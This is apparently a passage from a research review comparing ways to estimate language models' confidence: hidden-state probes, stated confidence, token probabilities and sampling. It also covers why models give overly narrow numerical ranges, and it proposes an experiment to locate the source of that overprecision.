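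Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied spread more directly by giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities give its entire distribution for the next number. After about 100 numbers, that distribution closely matched the one that had generated the list. The model's spread was therefore about right on this task, though the prompt supplied all the evidence.

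When the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's distribution moved quickly to the new average. It also widened, then took about 300 tokens to narrow again, so its spread wasn't just the scatter of the whole list. A forecaster who assumed that all the numbers came from one fixed bell curve would have adapted far more slowly. Even after 300 numbers with the new average, they would expect about 392, with a standard deviation of 196 instead of 100.

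The hidden states for different averages lay along a curve, and those for different spreads lay along another. Probes identified the average with up to 99% accuracy. The researchers didn't train probes for the spread, so the evidence that hidden states hold it is the visible curve and the effect of steering. They took hidden states from lists with an average of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards the states for 700. Halfway there, the model's distribution was centred on 500 but much wider than before. Following the curve instead kept the width close to the original.

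This model therefore doesn't encode the average and the spread independently. Sarfati and colleagues also added the shift for a new average to the shift for a new spread, and the result didn't match the hidden states the model produces when both change. Steering along a single direction to widen a model's ranges may well move its best estimate too.

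## Does access to internals give better confidence estimates than querying?

Access to internals usually gives better confidence estimates than asking a model to state its confidence as a number, but the advantage is often small. It can disappear when the researcher samples the model's answers repeatedly, or trains a predictor on the model's replies to questions with known answers. A classifier that sees only the text of the question, or of the model's reasoning, sometimes does nearly as well as a probe of the model's internals.

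### An early comparison on GPT-3

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3's stated confidence with scores based on its token probabilities, using five sets of questions on subjects such as law, business ethics and arithmetic. The paper calls the scores white-box, though they require only grey-box access.

One score used only the probabilities of the tokens in the final result, such as the "35" in "Answer: 35". When the prompt asked for several guesses, this score had an average AUROC of 0.62, against 0.54 for stated confidence. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the averages were 0.55 and 0.50. Token probabilities were better, but neither method was very useful for spotting wrong answers.

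The calibration figures are harder to interpret. With step-by-step reasoning, the probability of the whole reply had an ECE of 0.623 on a set of date puzzles, and GPT-3 got 62.3% of them right. ECE also matched accuracy almost exactly on three of the other four sets. This happens when the confidence is close to zero for every answer, as it is for long replies. Xiong and colleagues evidently didn't rescale the scores using known answers, so these ECEs mostly reflect the length of the replies.

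### Three methods on the same 842 questions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, a hidden-state probe and sampling agreement. They fixed their hypotheses and criteria for success in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems, for a total of 30 combinations of model and question set. Each set had 500 questions, with a fifth reserved for testing.

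For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers assigned each label a fixed probability. For sampling agreement, they sampled ten answers to each question. The probe's input was the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

All three methods gave usable results on 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations. The models had answered 28% of these correctly.

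| | Stated confidence | Probe | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 groups | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| ECE, 10 groups | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0017 | 0.0022 | 0.0081 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0316 | 0.0515 | 0.0637 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score, while sampling agreement has the worst ECE and the best Brier score. Murphy's split of the Brier score explains the reversal. The uncertainty term is the same for all three methods, because they cover the same answers:

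```
uncertainty        = 0.2815 × (1 − 0.2815)    = 0.2023

stated confidence  : 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 = 0.1724
probe              : 0.0022 − 0.0515 + 0.2023 = 0.1530
sampling agreement : 0.0081 − 0.0637 + 0.2023 = 0.1467
```

(The sums differ slightly from the published Brier scores because answers in the same group don't all have the same confidence.) Sampling agreement is about 0.006 worse than stated confidence on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. ECE doesn't measure resolution, so it reflects only the difference in reliability.

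Stated confidence had a low ECE of 0.037 because it stayed close to the average success rate, and in 9 of the 10 combinations of model and question set it never went above 50%. But the researchers had already used known answers to recalibrate the scores separately for each combination. Before recalibration, when the prompt asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. The low ECE is therefore evidence that the recalibration worked, not that these models state their confidence well.

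Recalibrating each combination separately also gives every method some resolution, even one with no information about individual questions. After the adjustment, such a method would give each question the average accuracy for its combination, which still separates easy sets from hard ones. The three methods share this benefit, so their relative differences within a single set of questions may be larger than those in the table.

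The probe was also at a disadvantage because Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict whether the model's ten answers would disagree, rather than whether an answer was right. In effect, it estimated sampling agreement from the question alone, and it reached 81% of sampling agreement's resolution with about a tenth of the compute. A probe trained on correctness might have done better, so the result is weak evidence that sampling beats hidden states in general.

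The researchers predicted that sampling agreement would have the best ECE and stated confidence the worst. The prediction failed: on the larger but unmatched sets of test questions, all three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. They also planned to compare the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, but the base version used essentially only two of the five labels, which left too little variation to study.

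### Results that depend on the prompt

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether different ways of asking gave similar results. Besides the number from 0 to 100 and the five labels, they offered the model a bet in which it got one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and zero for passing. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so the model should answer only when p is above two thirds.

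The required rank correlation between any two formats was at least 0.60, but the actual correlations were 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the bet, and −0.07 between the number and the bet. Even when models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they declined the bet 27% of the time, which is inconsistent with being 90% sure.

The correlations involving the number are low partly because most of the numbers were nearly the same, but that can't explain the low correlation between the label and the bet. All five models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent. For models like these, a probe's advantage over "stated confidence" depends heavily on which form of the question the researcher used.

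Token probabilities have a similar weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, 20 settings in all. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its length-normalized probability. That text was either the question followed by "Answer:" or the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and its probability.

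| Averages over 20 settings | AUROC | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 | – |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 | 0.149 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 | 0.732 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than estimates from the model's internals when the researcher uses the bare question, but a lower one with the original prompt. Counting only clear differences, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 settings. ECE hardly changed on average, but only because confidence went from mostly too low to too high.

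Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was alone enough to erase stated confidence's lead in AUROC. When the models chose between printed options instead of writing an answer, the method with the highest AUROC never changed. Kim and Kang note that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about which method is better. Differences in prompts may explain some of this disagreement.

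### Sampling against token probabilities

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared sampling methods, token probabilities and a "judge" model that labels an answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. The judge was either the model that gave the answer or a different one. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and compared each answer with 15 more sampled answers to the same question. The results below are for the best method of each kind on Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old model.

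| F1 score | Sampling | Token probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| NQ-Open (facts) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

To compute an F1 score, researchers accept every answer above some confidence threshold, then combine the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that were accepted. The score is easy to overrate because accepting every answer already gives an F1 of 2a/(1 + a), where a is the fraction of answers the model gets right. Gemini got about 70% of the SVAMP problems right, so accepting everything would score 0.82. Token probabilities and sampling improve on that only a little. The judge does worse, and the answers it accepted were right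 71% of the time, hardly more often than the rest.

Sampling beat token probabilities on all six datasets, but it used 16 responses per question where token probabilities needed one. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried six sampling scores but only two token scores, so comparing the best score of each kind favoured sampling. That could explain the whole gap on the three datasets where it is one or two points.

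### How much the text alone can predict

Probes look strong compared with stated confidence, but stated confidence is a weak baseline. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for example, predicted whether answers were right with about 75% accuracy from the hidden states at the first output token, and found prompted confidence poorly calibrated. A harder test is whether a probe beats a classifier that has no access to the model at all.

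Ghosh and colleagues compared probes with a classifier based on word counts in the question, with more weight on rare words. On factual questions, the probes began to work on average about 7% of the way through the layers, but in 9 of 11 combinations the word-count classifier did at least as well as the probe at that depth. The probes' early success therefore doesn't show that the model recognizes almost immediately whether it can recall a fact. Questions about certain subjects are harder than others, and a classifier can infer the subject from the words.

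The researchers excluded combinations in which no layer's probe beat the word counts. Probes in later layers beat the word counts in all 11 remaining combinations, but the exclusion makes this weaker evidence for probes. On school arithmetic, word counts predicted little, and the probes were clearly better.

Three other studies from 2026 gave probes stronger rivals:

- Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether Qwen3 models had solved hard mathematics problems. The rival used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked.
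- Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, read the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had given an answer. The rival combined token probabilities with facts about the puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof.
- Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, added irrelevant details to physics problems, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and predicted whether changing them would lower the model's confidence in the right answer. The rival was a classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

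| AUROC | Hidden states | Best rival listed above |
|---|---|---|
| Subhnil and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Kirin, second set of puzzles | 0.683 | 0.681 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 0.760 | 0.727 |

Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a lead under 0.05 wouldn't count as evidence that a probe was using information in the hidden states. Their probe's lead was too large to be chance but was below 0.05. But adding the probe's score to the eleven text features improved the prediction, so the hidden states contributed something those features missed.

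In the physics study, the lead of 0.033 could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.141. The probe had the better Brier score, but the entropy classifier had the better ECE. The study is also only indirect evidence about confidence in answers, because its target was sensitivity to irrelevant details, not correctness.

In Kirin's results, the probe's advantage depended on the baseline. On a first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities alone. Prompt length and proof depth, which require no information from the model, reached 0.686. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new puzzles, fixed the analysis in advance, and included question features in the baseline. The probe no longer beat the baseline on these puzzles. Combining the probe with the baseline gave 0.734, an improvement of 0.053 over the baseline alone that narrowly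 missed statistical significance.

The probe detected more than puzzle difficulty, though. Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant, and the probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. A word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. The probe's scores did help predict how the reasoning would end, but much of that signal was visible in the text.

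*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states add little to a good baseline. Using hidden states raised the accuracy of predicting correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best classifier based on the prompt, a difference within the noise.

A second language model can also predict whether a model's answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict from questions and responses which of their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. On factual questions, Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage of about 5% for probes on a model's own hidden states over probes on another model's, but it appeared consistently only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Two models are both right or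 both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so on an ordinary test a probe on another model's states does nearly as well.

### Giving the black-box method the same labels

Probes, unlike stated confidence, also benefit from training on answers marked right or wrong. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, trained a querying method on such answers too. After the model answers, the researcher asks it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it can explain its answer. A linear classifier trained on the marked answers then uses the probability of "yes" for each question to predict whether the model's answer is right. If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, the researcher can estimate them by asking each question several times.

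On two sets of open-ended questions, this method beat a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states, and on other sets it often came close. The models included versions of Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters. The method also worked on GPT-4o-mini, for which nobody outside OpenAI can train such a classifier. On school arithmetic it reached an AUROC of 0.73, while semantic entropy and a single question about confidence each reached 0.55.

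The hidden-state classifier used only the state at the last token, so a better-designed probe might have outperformed the follow-up questions. Those questions also make the model process its answer further, and a state saved earlier can't include that processing. The 50 replies can be useful together even if no single reply measures confidence well. Part of the usual gap between probes and stated confidence therefore comes from training on marked answers rather than from access to internals.

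### Conditions for a fair comparison

These studies suggest what a convincing comparison would need:

1. **The same model, questions and answers for every method.** *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this for four methods, using the same 1,000 questions in each language. The report should also print the full prompts, since Kim and Kang could reverse the result by changing one.
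2. **The same marked answers for every method.** A stated number or an agreement score should get the same chance of recalibration as a probe.
3. **Separate questions for training and testing.** Kirin found that an earlier version of the work had put answers to the same question on both sides, which inflated the results. The marks need checking as well. When Kirin doubled the limit on the length of replies to arithmetic problems, the share counted as right rose from 61% to 94%, so many of the "wrong" answers had merely run out of room.
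4. **Equal cost, or a clear statement of the difference.** Ten samples should compete with ten stated confidences or a probe averaged over ten answers, not with one of each. For probes, the cost also includes collecting marked answers and running an open model.
5. **Rivals that use only text.** These should include the words of the question, its difficulty and the visible reasoning.
6. **Tests on unfamiliar subjects.** When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, their probe still had an AUROC of 0.750. But about 37% of comparison runs with shuffled labels did at least as well, so they don't claim that it generalizes. Xi and colleagues' probe, by contrast, passed a test of this kind on new sets of factual questions.
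7. **Both calibration and discrimination, with an interval for the difference.** Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe, for example, beat the stated probabilities on ECE but not on AUROC.

No study described here meets all seven criteria. Ghosh and colleagues come close by matching questions and metrics, but their methods differ tenfold in cost and their probe had a different target. Sam and colleagues equalized the labels but not the number of queries.

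### Small open models and large commercial ones

Combining results from separate studies is riskier still, because researchers tend to use white-box and black-box methods on different models. The largest model has 7 billion parameters in Ghosh and colleagues' study and 8 billion in Subhnil and colleagues', while Kirin's main model has 2.6 billion. Much of the black-box research covers commercial models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5, whose hidden states outsiders can't read.

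Comparisons on small models probably make probes look better than they are, because small models are especially bad at stating confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites results for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters in which probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to guessing. In Tao and colleagues' test, GPT-5's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.72, which is within the range of those probes. Probes might still add information for GPT-5, since its hidden states may also be more informative than a small model's. The two results also come from different questions, so they aren't directly comparable.

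Comparing methods across different models can also hide a real advantage of access to internals. A commercial model's stated confidence may have a better ECE than a small model's probe only because the commercial model is right more often, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

Researchers can avoid the problem by running black-box methods on open models, as Sam and colleagues did with Llama 3 70B. Some large models in black-box benchmarks also have public weights. Wang and Zhang's benchmark includes DeepSeek-V3.2, so anyone with enough computing power could save its hidden states on the same questions and train a probe on them.

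## What is not yet known about overprecision inside models?

Nobody yet knows whether a model's hidden states contain a better range when the range it states is too narrow. In April 2025, Bahaj and colleagues listed the black-box setting among their study's limitations and noted "a lack of research on overprecision in white-box settings". By early December 2026, other researchers had studied parts of the problem, but none seems to have published a white-box study of overprecision itself.

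### How far the gap has closed

Piskorz and colleagues came closest, but their probe predicted the spread of a model's own answers, and they didn't check its ranges against the truth. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, did check estimates from hidden states against the truth, but only single estimates, not ranges. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences about the statistics of US counties, then trained a linear probe to predict the true values from its hidden states. On common statistics, such as population, the model's written answers were at least as good as the probe's. On rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe ranked the counties much more accurately. Adjusting the written answers with known values wouldn't have closed that gap unless it changed their order. A model's written numbers can therefore leave out information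 that its hidden states contain, but this doesn't show that they leave out uncertainty.

Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, produced price ranges and compared them with true prices. They replaced the output layer of Mistral 7B with one that predicts 200 quantiles, then retrained the whole model on product descriptions and prices, so we can learn little from those ranges about the original model. They also trained predictors on text embeddings (vectors that summarize a text) from a separate model that they left unchanged. But that model only encoded the descriptions, so it gave no ranges of its own to compare.

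Other recent papers address related questions. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds conformal ranges for ratings from a model's raw scores for the tokens 1 to 5. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses hidden states in conformal prediction, but produces sets of possible answers instead of numerical ranges. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) steers a model until its answer changes, and treats the answer as uncertain if little steering was needed.

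| Access | Is the answer right? | How much do the model's numerical answers vary? | Do its ranges contain the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Wang and Zhang's 24 methods | Repeated sampling | Bahaj and colleagues; Qin and Andriushchenko; Hobor and colleagues |
| Token probabilities | P(True); Kim and Kang | *The Shape of Beliefs* | Epstein and colleagues, for one model; *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, for ratings |
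| Hidden states | Sarfati and colleagues; *Beyond Surface Statistics* | Piskorz and colleagues | **Empty** for a model's own ranges; price predictors by Vedula and colleagues |
| Intervention | Kumaran and colleagues; Miao and Ungar; *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | *The Shape of Beliefs*, for lists of numbers | **Empty** |

### Why the cells are empty

Researchers usually train probes on existing labels, and most question sets only let them mark an answer right or wrong. Qin and Andriushchenko similarly complain that forecasting tests mostly use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. General theories of uncertainty have the same focus. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which offers a framework for methods that use anything from single components to the meanings of whole answers, defines an estimator as a function that returns one score. One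 score can rank answers by risk, but a range needs two limits in the units of the question.

Each numerical question also has one true value and no true spread, so a researcher can't tell from a single miss that a range was too narrow. Even well-calibrated 90% ranges miss one time in ten. LifeEval avoids this problem by using life tables, which provide a true spread, but few subjects have anything similar. The pinball loss is a more general solution because it lets a probe learn quantiles from one outcome per question, if there are enough questions.

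The width of a range is hard to locate inside a model because the numbers span several tokens. A stated confidence is one short number, so a researcher can study the hidden state just before it. But when a model writes a range, it has already written the lower limit by the time it starts on the upper one, so the researcher has to look for the width before the range begins or follow it across all the tokens.

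Finally, the best-known models are closed, so outsiders can't read their hidden states. This only partly explains the gap in knowledge, because open models are overprecise too and their hidden states can be read. Epstein and colleagues found that several open models gave ranges that were too narrow. GLM-4.7, which has public weights, reached only 62.7% coverage in Qin and Andriushchenko's test of 90% ranges.

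### Three possible sources of overprecision

Suppose a model gives a 90% range for the length of a river. It processes the question, forms some internal spread over possible lengths, and writes a range. If it answered many times with a single length instead, those samples would have a spread of their own. The stated range could be too narrow because of a loss at any of three points, and the losses multiply:

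```
needed / stated = (needed / internal) × (internal / sampled) × (sampled / stated)
```

Each term is the width of a range, and "needed" is the width that would contain the truth 90% of the time. If the needed width is 240 km, the internal width 120 km, the sampled width 80 km and the stated width 40 km, the stated range is too narrow by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. A researcher can measure the stated and sampled widths directly and estimate the needed width from many questions. The internal width is harder to measure, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

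**The model's internal spread may be too narrow for the information it has.** In that case, its stated ranges and its samples would be about equally narrow, its hidden states would contain no sign of which ranges were going to miss, and more sampling wouldn't help.

**A model's sampled answers may span a narrower range than the spread represented in its hidden states.** Reinforcement learning could cause this by concentrating probability on the likeliest answer, or a decoding rule could cause it by discarding unlikely tokens. The sampled range would then miss the true answer too often, but the hidden states would still show which questions needed wider ranges. If reinforcement learning is responsible, samples from the base version of the same model should span a wider range and contain the true answer more often.

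**The stated range is narrower than the samples.** In this case the model's sampled answers vary about as much as they should, but its stated range doesn't reflect that variation. Ranges made from the samples would contain the truth about 90% of the time without correction. *SelfReflect* (2025) studies a related problem with answers in words, testing whether 20 models can summarize in one reply the different answers they might give. It finds that explicit sampling makes honest summaries possible. Sarfati and colleagues concluded that their forecaster's overconfidence was "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". But they studied the probability of an event, and their conclusion may not apply to the width of a range.

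The perception-tunnel hypothesis of Epstein and colleagues combines the last two sources. If each reply uses a 65% slice of the full distribution, the hypothesis predicts coverage of about 59% for stated 90% ranges and 90% for the combined limits of many such ranges. If each single answer is a random draw from its reply's slice, a 90% range made from many answers should cover about 70%, because answers near the ends of the full distribution appear in few slices. These three predictions are far enough apart that a fairly small experiment could test them.

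### An experiment on one open model

The design proposed below borrows parts from several studies, but nobody seems to have run it. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the open models that Epstein and colleagues tested, would be suitable because it comes in both base and chat versions, though it is no longer new.

The researcher could use 3,000 questions about county statistics of the kind Buckmann and colleagues used. Population is best left out because Llama 3 8B often recalled it exactly, and a memorized fact doesn't call for a wide range. About 2,000 questions would be for training. The other 1,000 should come from different states, as in Buckmann and colleagues' tests, so that a predictor can't succeed by memorizing what is typical of a state. The researcher would shuffle those 1,000 and use half for conformal correction and half for testing. All calculations would use logarithms so that large numbers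 don't dominate the interval score.

1. **Stated ranges.** Ask for a range that the model is 90% sure contains the answer, without the ambiguous phrase "confidence interval". Repeat this 100 times per question. Score one range chosen at random, and separately score the range from the 5th percentile of the lower limits to the 95th percentile of the upper limits.
2. **Sampled ranges.** Ask for a single best estimate 200 times, without discarding unlikely tokens. Use the 5th and 95th percentiles as the range, which leaves about ten answers beyond each end. Allow the same amount of reasoning as in the first step.
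3. **Probes.** Save the hidden state at the end of each question, before any request for a range. Train one quantile probe on the true answers and another of the same design on the model's samples.
4. **Rivals.** Train a predictor on the same true answers using only the text of the question. Train another using only the limits of the stated and sampled ranges.
5. **Comparison.** Apply the same conformal correction to every method, then compare interval scores on the 500 test questions.

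The probe trained on samples is a check on the method. If it can't recover the spread of the model's own answers, little can be concluded from the truth-trained probe's failure to improve on the rivals. Even if the sample-trained probe succeeds, the truth-trained probe may have too little data, since it gets one outcome per question instead of 200. Buckmann and colleagues often needed only a few dozen known values for good single estimates, but estimating the ends of a range takes more. Of 50 true answers, only two or three should fall below the 5% quantile, compared with about 100 of 2,000. The researcher should therefore check whether the truth-trained probe is still improving as its training set grows.

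If one source accounts for nearly all the overprecision, the results should look like this:

| Main source | Sampled ranges, uncorrected | Probe trained on the truth, against the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Information poorer than the internal spread implies | About as narrow as stated ranges; miss too often | No better |
| Samples narrower than the internal spread | About as narrow as stated ranges; miss too often | Better interval score |
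| Stated range narrower than the samples | Wider than stated ranges; coverage near 90% | Little or no better than sampled ranges |

### Why coverage alone can't be the test

A probe trained on the true values gets good coverage almost by construction, because the pinball loss pushes it towards 90% coverage whatever the hidden states contain. If 90% of the counties in the training set had unemployment rates between 2% and 7%, a probe that ignored the hidden states completely could give "2% to 7%" for every county and include the true rate about 90% of the time on similar counties.

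Vedula and colleagues' results on Amazon products show that good calibration can mean little. They measure calibration error as the average gap between the share of true prices below each predicted quantile and the intended share. Their skill score is 0 for predictions no better than a reference forecast and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Predictor | Calibration error | Average width of 95% range, relative to the price | Skill score |
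|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network on fixed text embeddings | 0.045 | 16.8 times | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbours on the same embeddings | 0.01 | 6.1 times | 0.42 |
| Retrained Mistral 7B | 0.042 | 0.92 times | 0.75 |

A researcher who looked only at calibration would have chosen the wrong predictor. The quantile network was about as well calibrated as the retrained Mistral but had almost no predictive skill. The nearest-neighbour method, which uses the prices of similar products, was the best calibrated of the three, but its ranges were more than six times as wide as Mistral's.

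The probe in the proposed experiment therefore has to beat both the text-only predictor and the corrected ranges on interval score. Beating the text-only predictor would suggest that the hidden states contain information that the question's wording doesn't reveal, and beating the corrected ranges as well would suggest that the model's output omits some of that information.

Even then, the probe might score better only because its ranges have better centres. Buckmann and colleagues found that hidden states can give better single estimates than the written answers, and a better centre can improve an interval score even if the width is no better. To isolate the width, the researcher should train a second version of the probe that uses the median of the model's samples as its centre and predicts only how far the limits should lie from it. The methods it is compared with should use the same centre.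 If the probe's advantage then disappears, the hidden states contained a better estimate but no better information about its uncertainty.

### How precise the results would be

With a true coverage of 90% and 500 test questions, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points:

```
√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134
```

The measured coverage would then usually lie between about 87% and 93%. That is precise enough to distinguish the perception tunnel's predictions of 59%, 70% and 90%, but not to tell 89% coverage from 90%. The conformal correction adds a similar amount of uncertainty because it depends on which 500 questions the researcher used to fit it. The combined standard error for corrected ranges is about 1.9 points.

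These figures assume that the questions are independent. If a model overestimates rents throughout Ohio, 20 questions about rents there provide much less evidence than 20 independent questions. Taking only a few questions from each state and resampling whole states to calculate the uncertainty would help. The same resampling should give an interval for the difference between two methods' interval scores, which a few bad misses can dominate.

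### Changing the width from inside

The researcher could steer the model towards wider or narrower ranges to test whether it uses what a successful probe finds. Varying the instructions about confidence, as Miao and Ungar did, could give a steering direction for width too, but an instruction to be unsure might only make the model write more cautiously.

Hints that change the evidence would be safer. If the model's median estimate for a river's length is 1,100 km, one prompt could mention a survey that put it between 1,000 and 1,210 km, and another a survey that put it between 550 and 2,200 km. Both ranges are centred on 1,100 km on a logarithmic scale, so the hints should change the width of the model's range more than its estimate. The average difference between the hidden states under the two prompts, over hundreds of questions and several wordings, gives a direction for width. The researcher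 would then add this direction to the hidden states on new questions without hints and measure the effect on stated ranges and samples.

If both widen, they probably depend on a shared internal spread. If only the stated ranges widen, the direction probably affects how the model reports a range. If neither changes, the model may not use that direction, or the researcher may have intervened at the wrong layer or token. Steering along a random direction of the same size would show how much any disturbance widens the ranges, and steering along the known direction for stated confidence would show whether "95% sure" and "a narrow range" have a common cause. The midpoints also need checking, because steering between averages in *The Shape of Beliefs* also changed the width, and steering the width could similarly shift the midpoints.

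Better coverage would again be weak evidence, because pushing every range outwards raises coverage automatically. A stronger test would be to push each question's range outwards in proportion to the error the probe predicts, then repeat the experiment with the same pushes shuffled among the questions. If the matched pushes give clearly better interval scores than the shuffled ones, the probe's information can improve the model's own ranges.

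### Is conformal correction enough in practice?

For many users, asking a model for ranges and correcting them is probably enough. The correction works whatever made the original ranges too narrow, and it works on closed models, which are often the most accurate. It needs known outcomes, but a company that estimates thousands of similar delivery times soon has plenty. In Epstein and colleagues' test, 500 known answers were enough to improve the interval scores substantially. A probe trained on the truth also needs known answers, and it requires an open model.

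Querying can also help show which questions need wider ranges. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, coverage was about 86% when a model finished after one round of searching and 65% when it took five, probably because it searched longer on harder questions. A correction could widen ranges more after a long search, without access to hidden states.

The correction is much less useful for one-off questions. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 about the population of Montreal in 2027, its answer included an unrequested "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. Someone who gets such a range in conversation has no set of similar questions with known answers and no stated confidence level to correct, so the range needs to be right when the model writes it. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their interval score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which a developer could do without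 knowing where the overprecision comes from. But if the main problem is missing information in the model, such training may only teach it to widen its ranges on broad kinds of question. If the hidden states already encode which particular estimates are unreliable, the model could learn to widen only those ranges.
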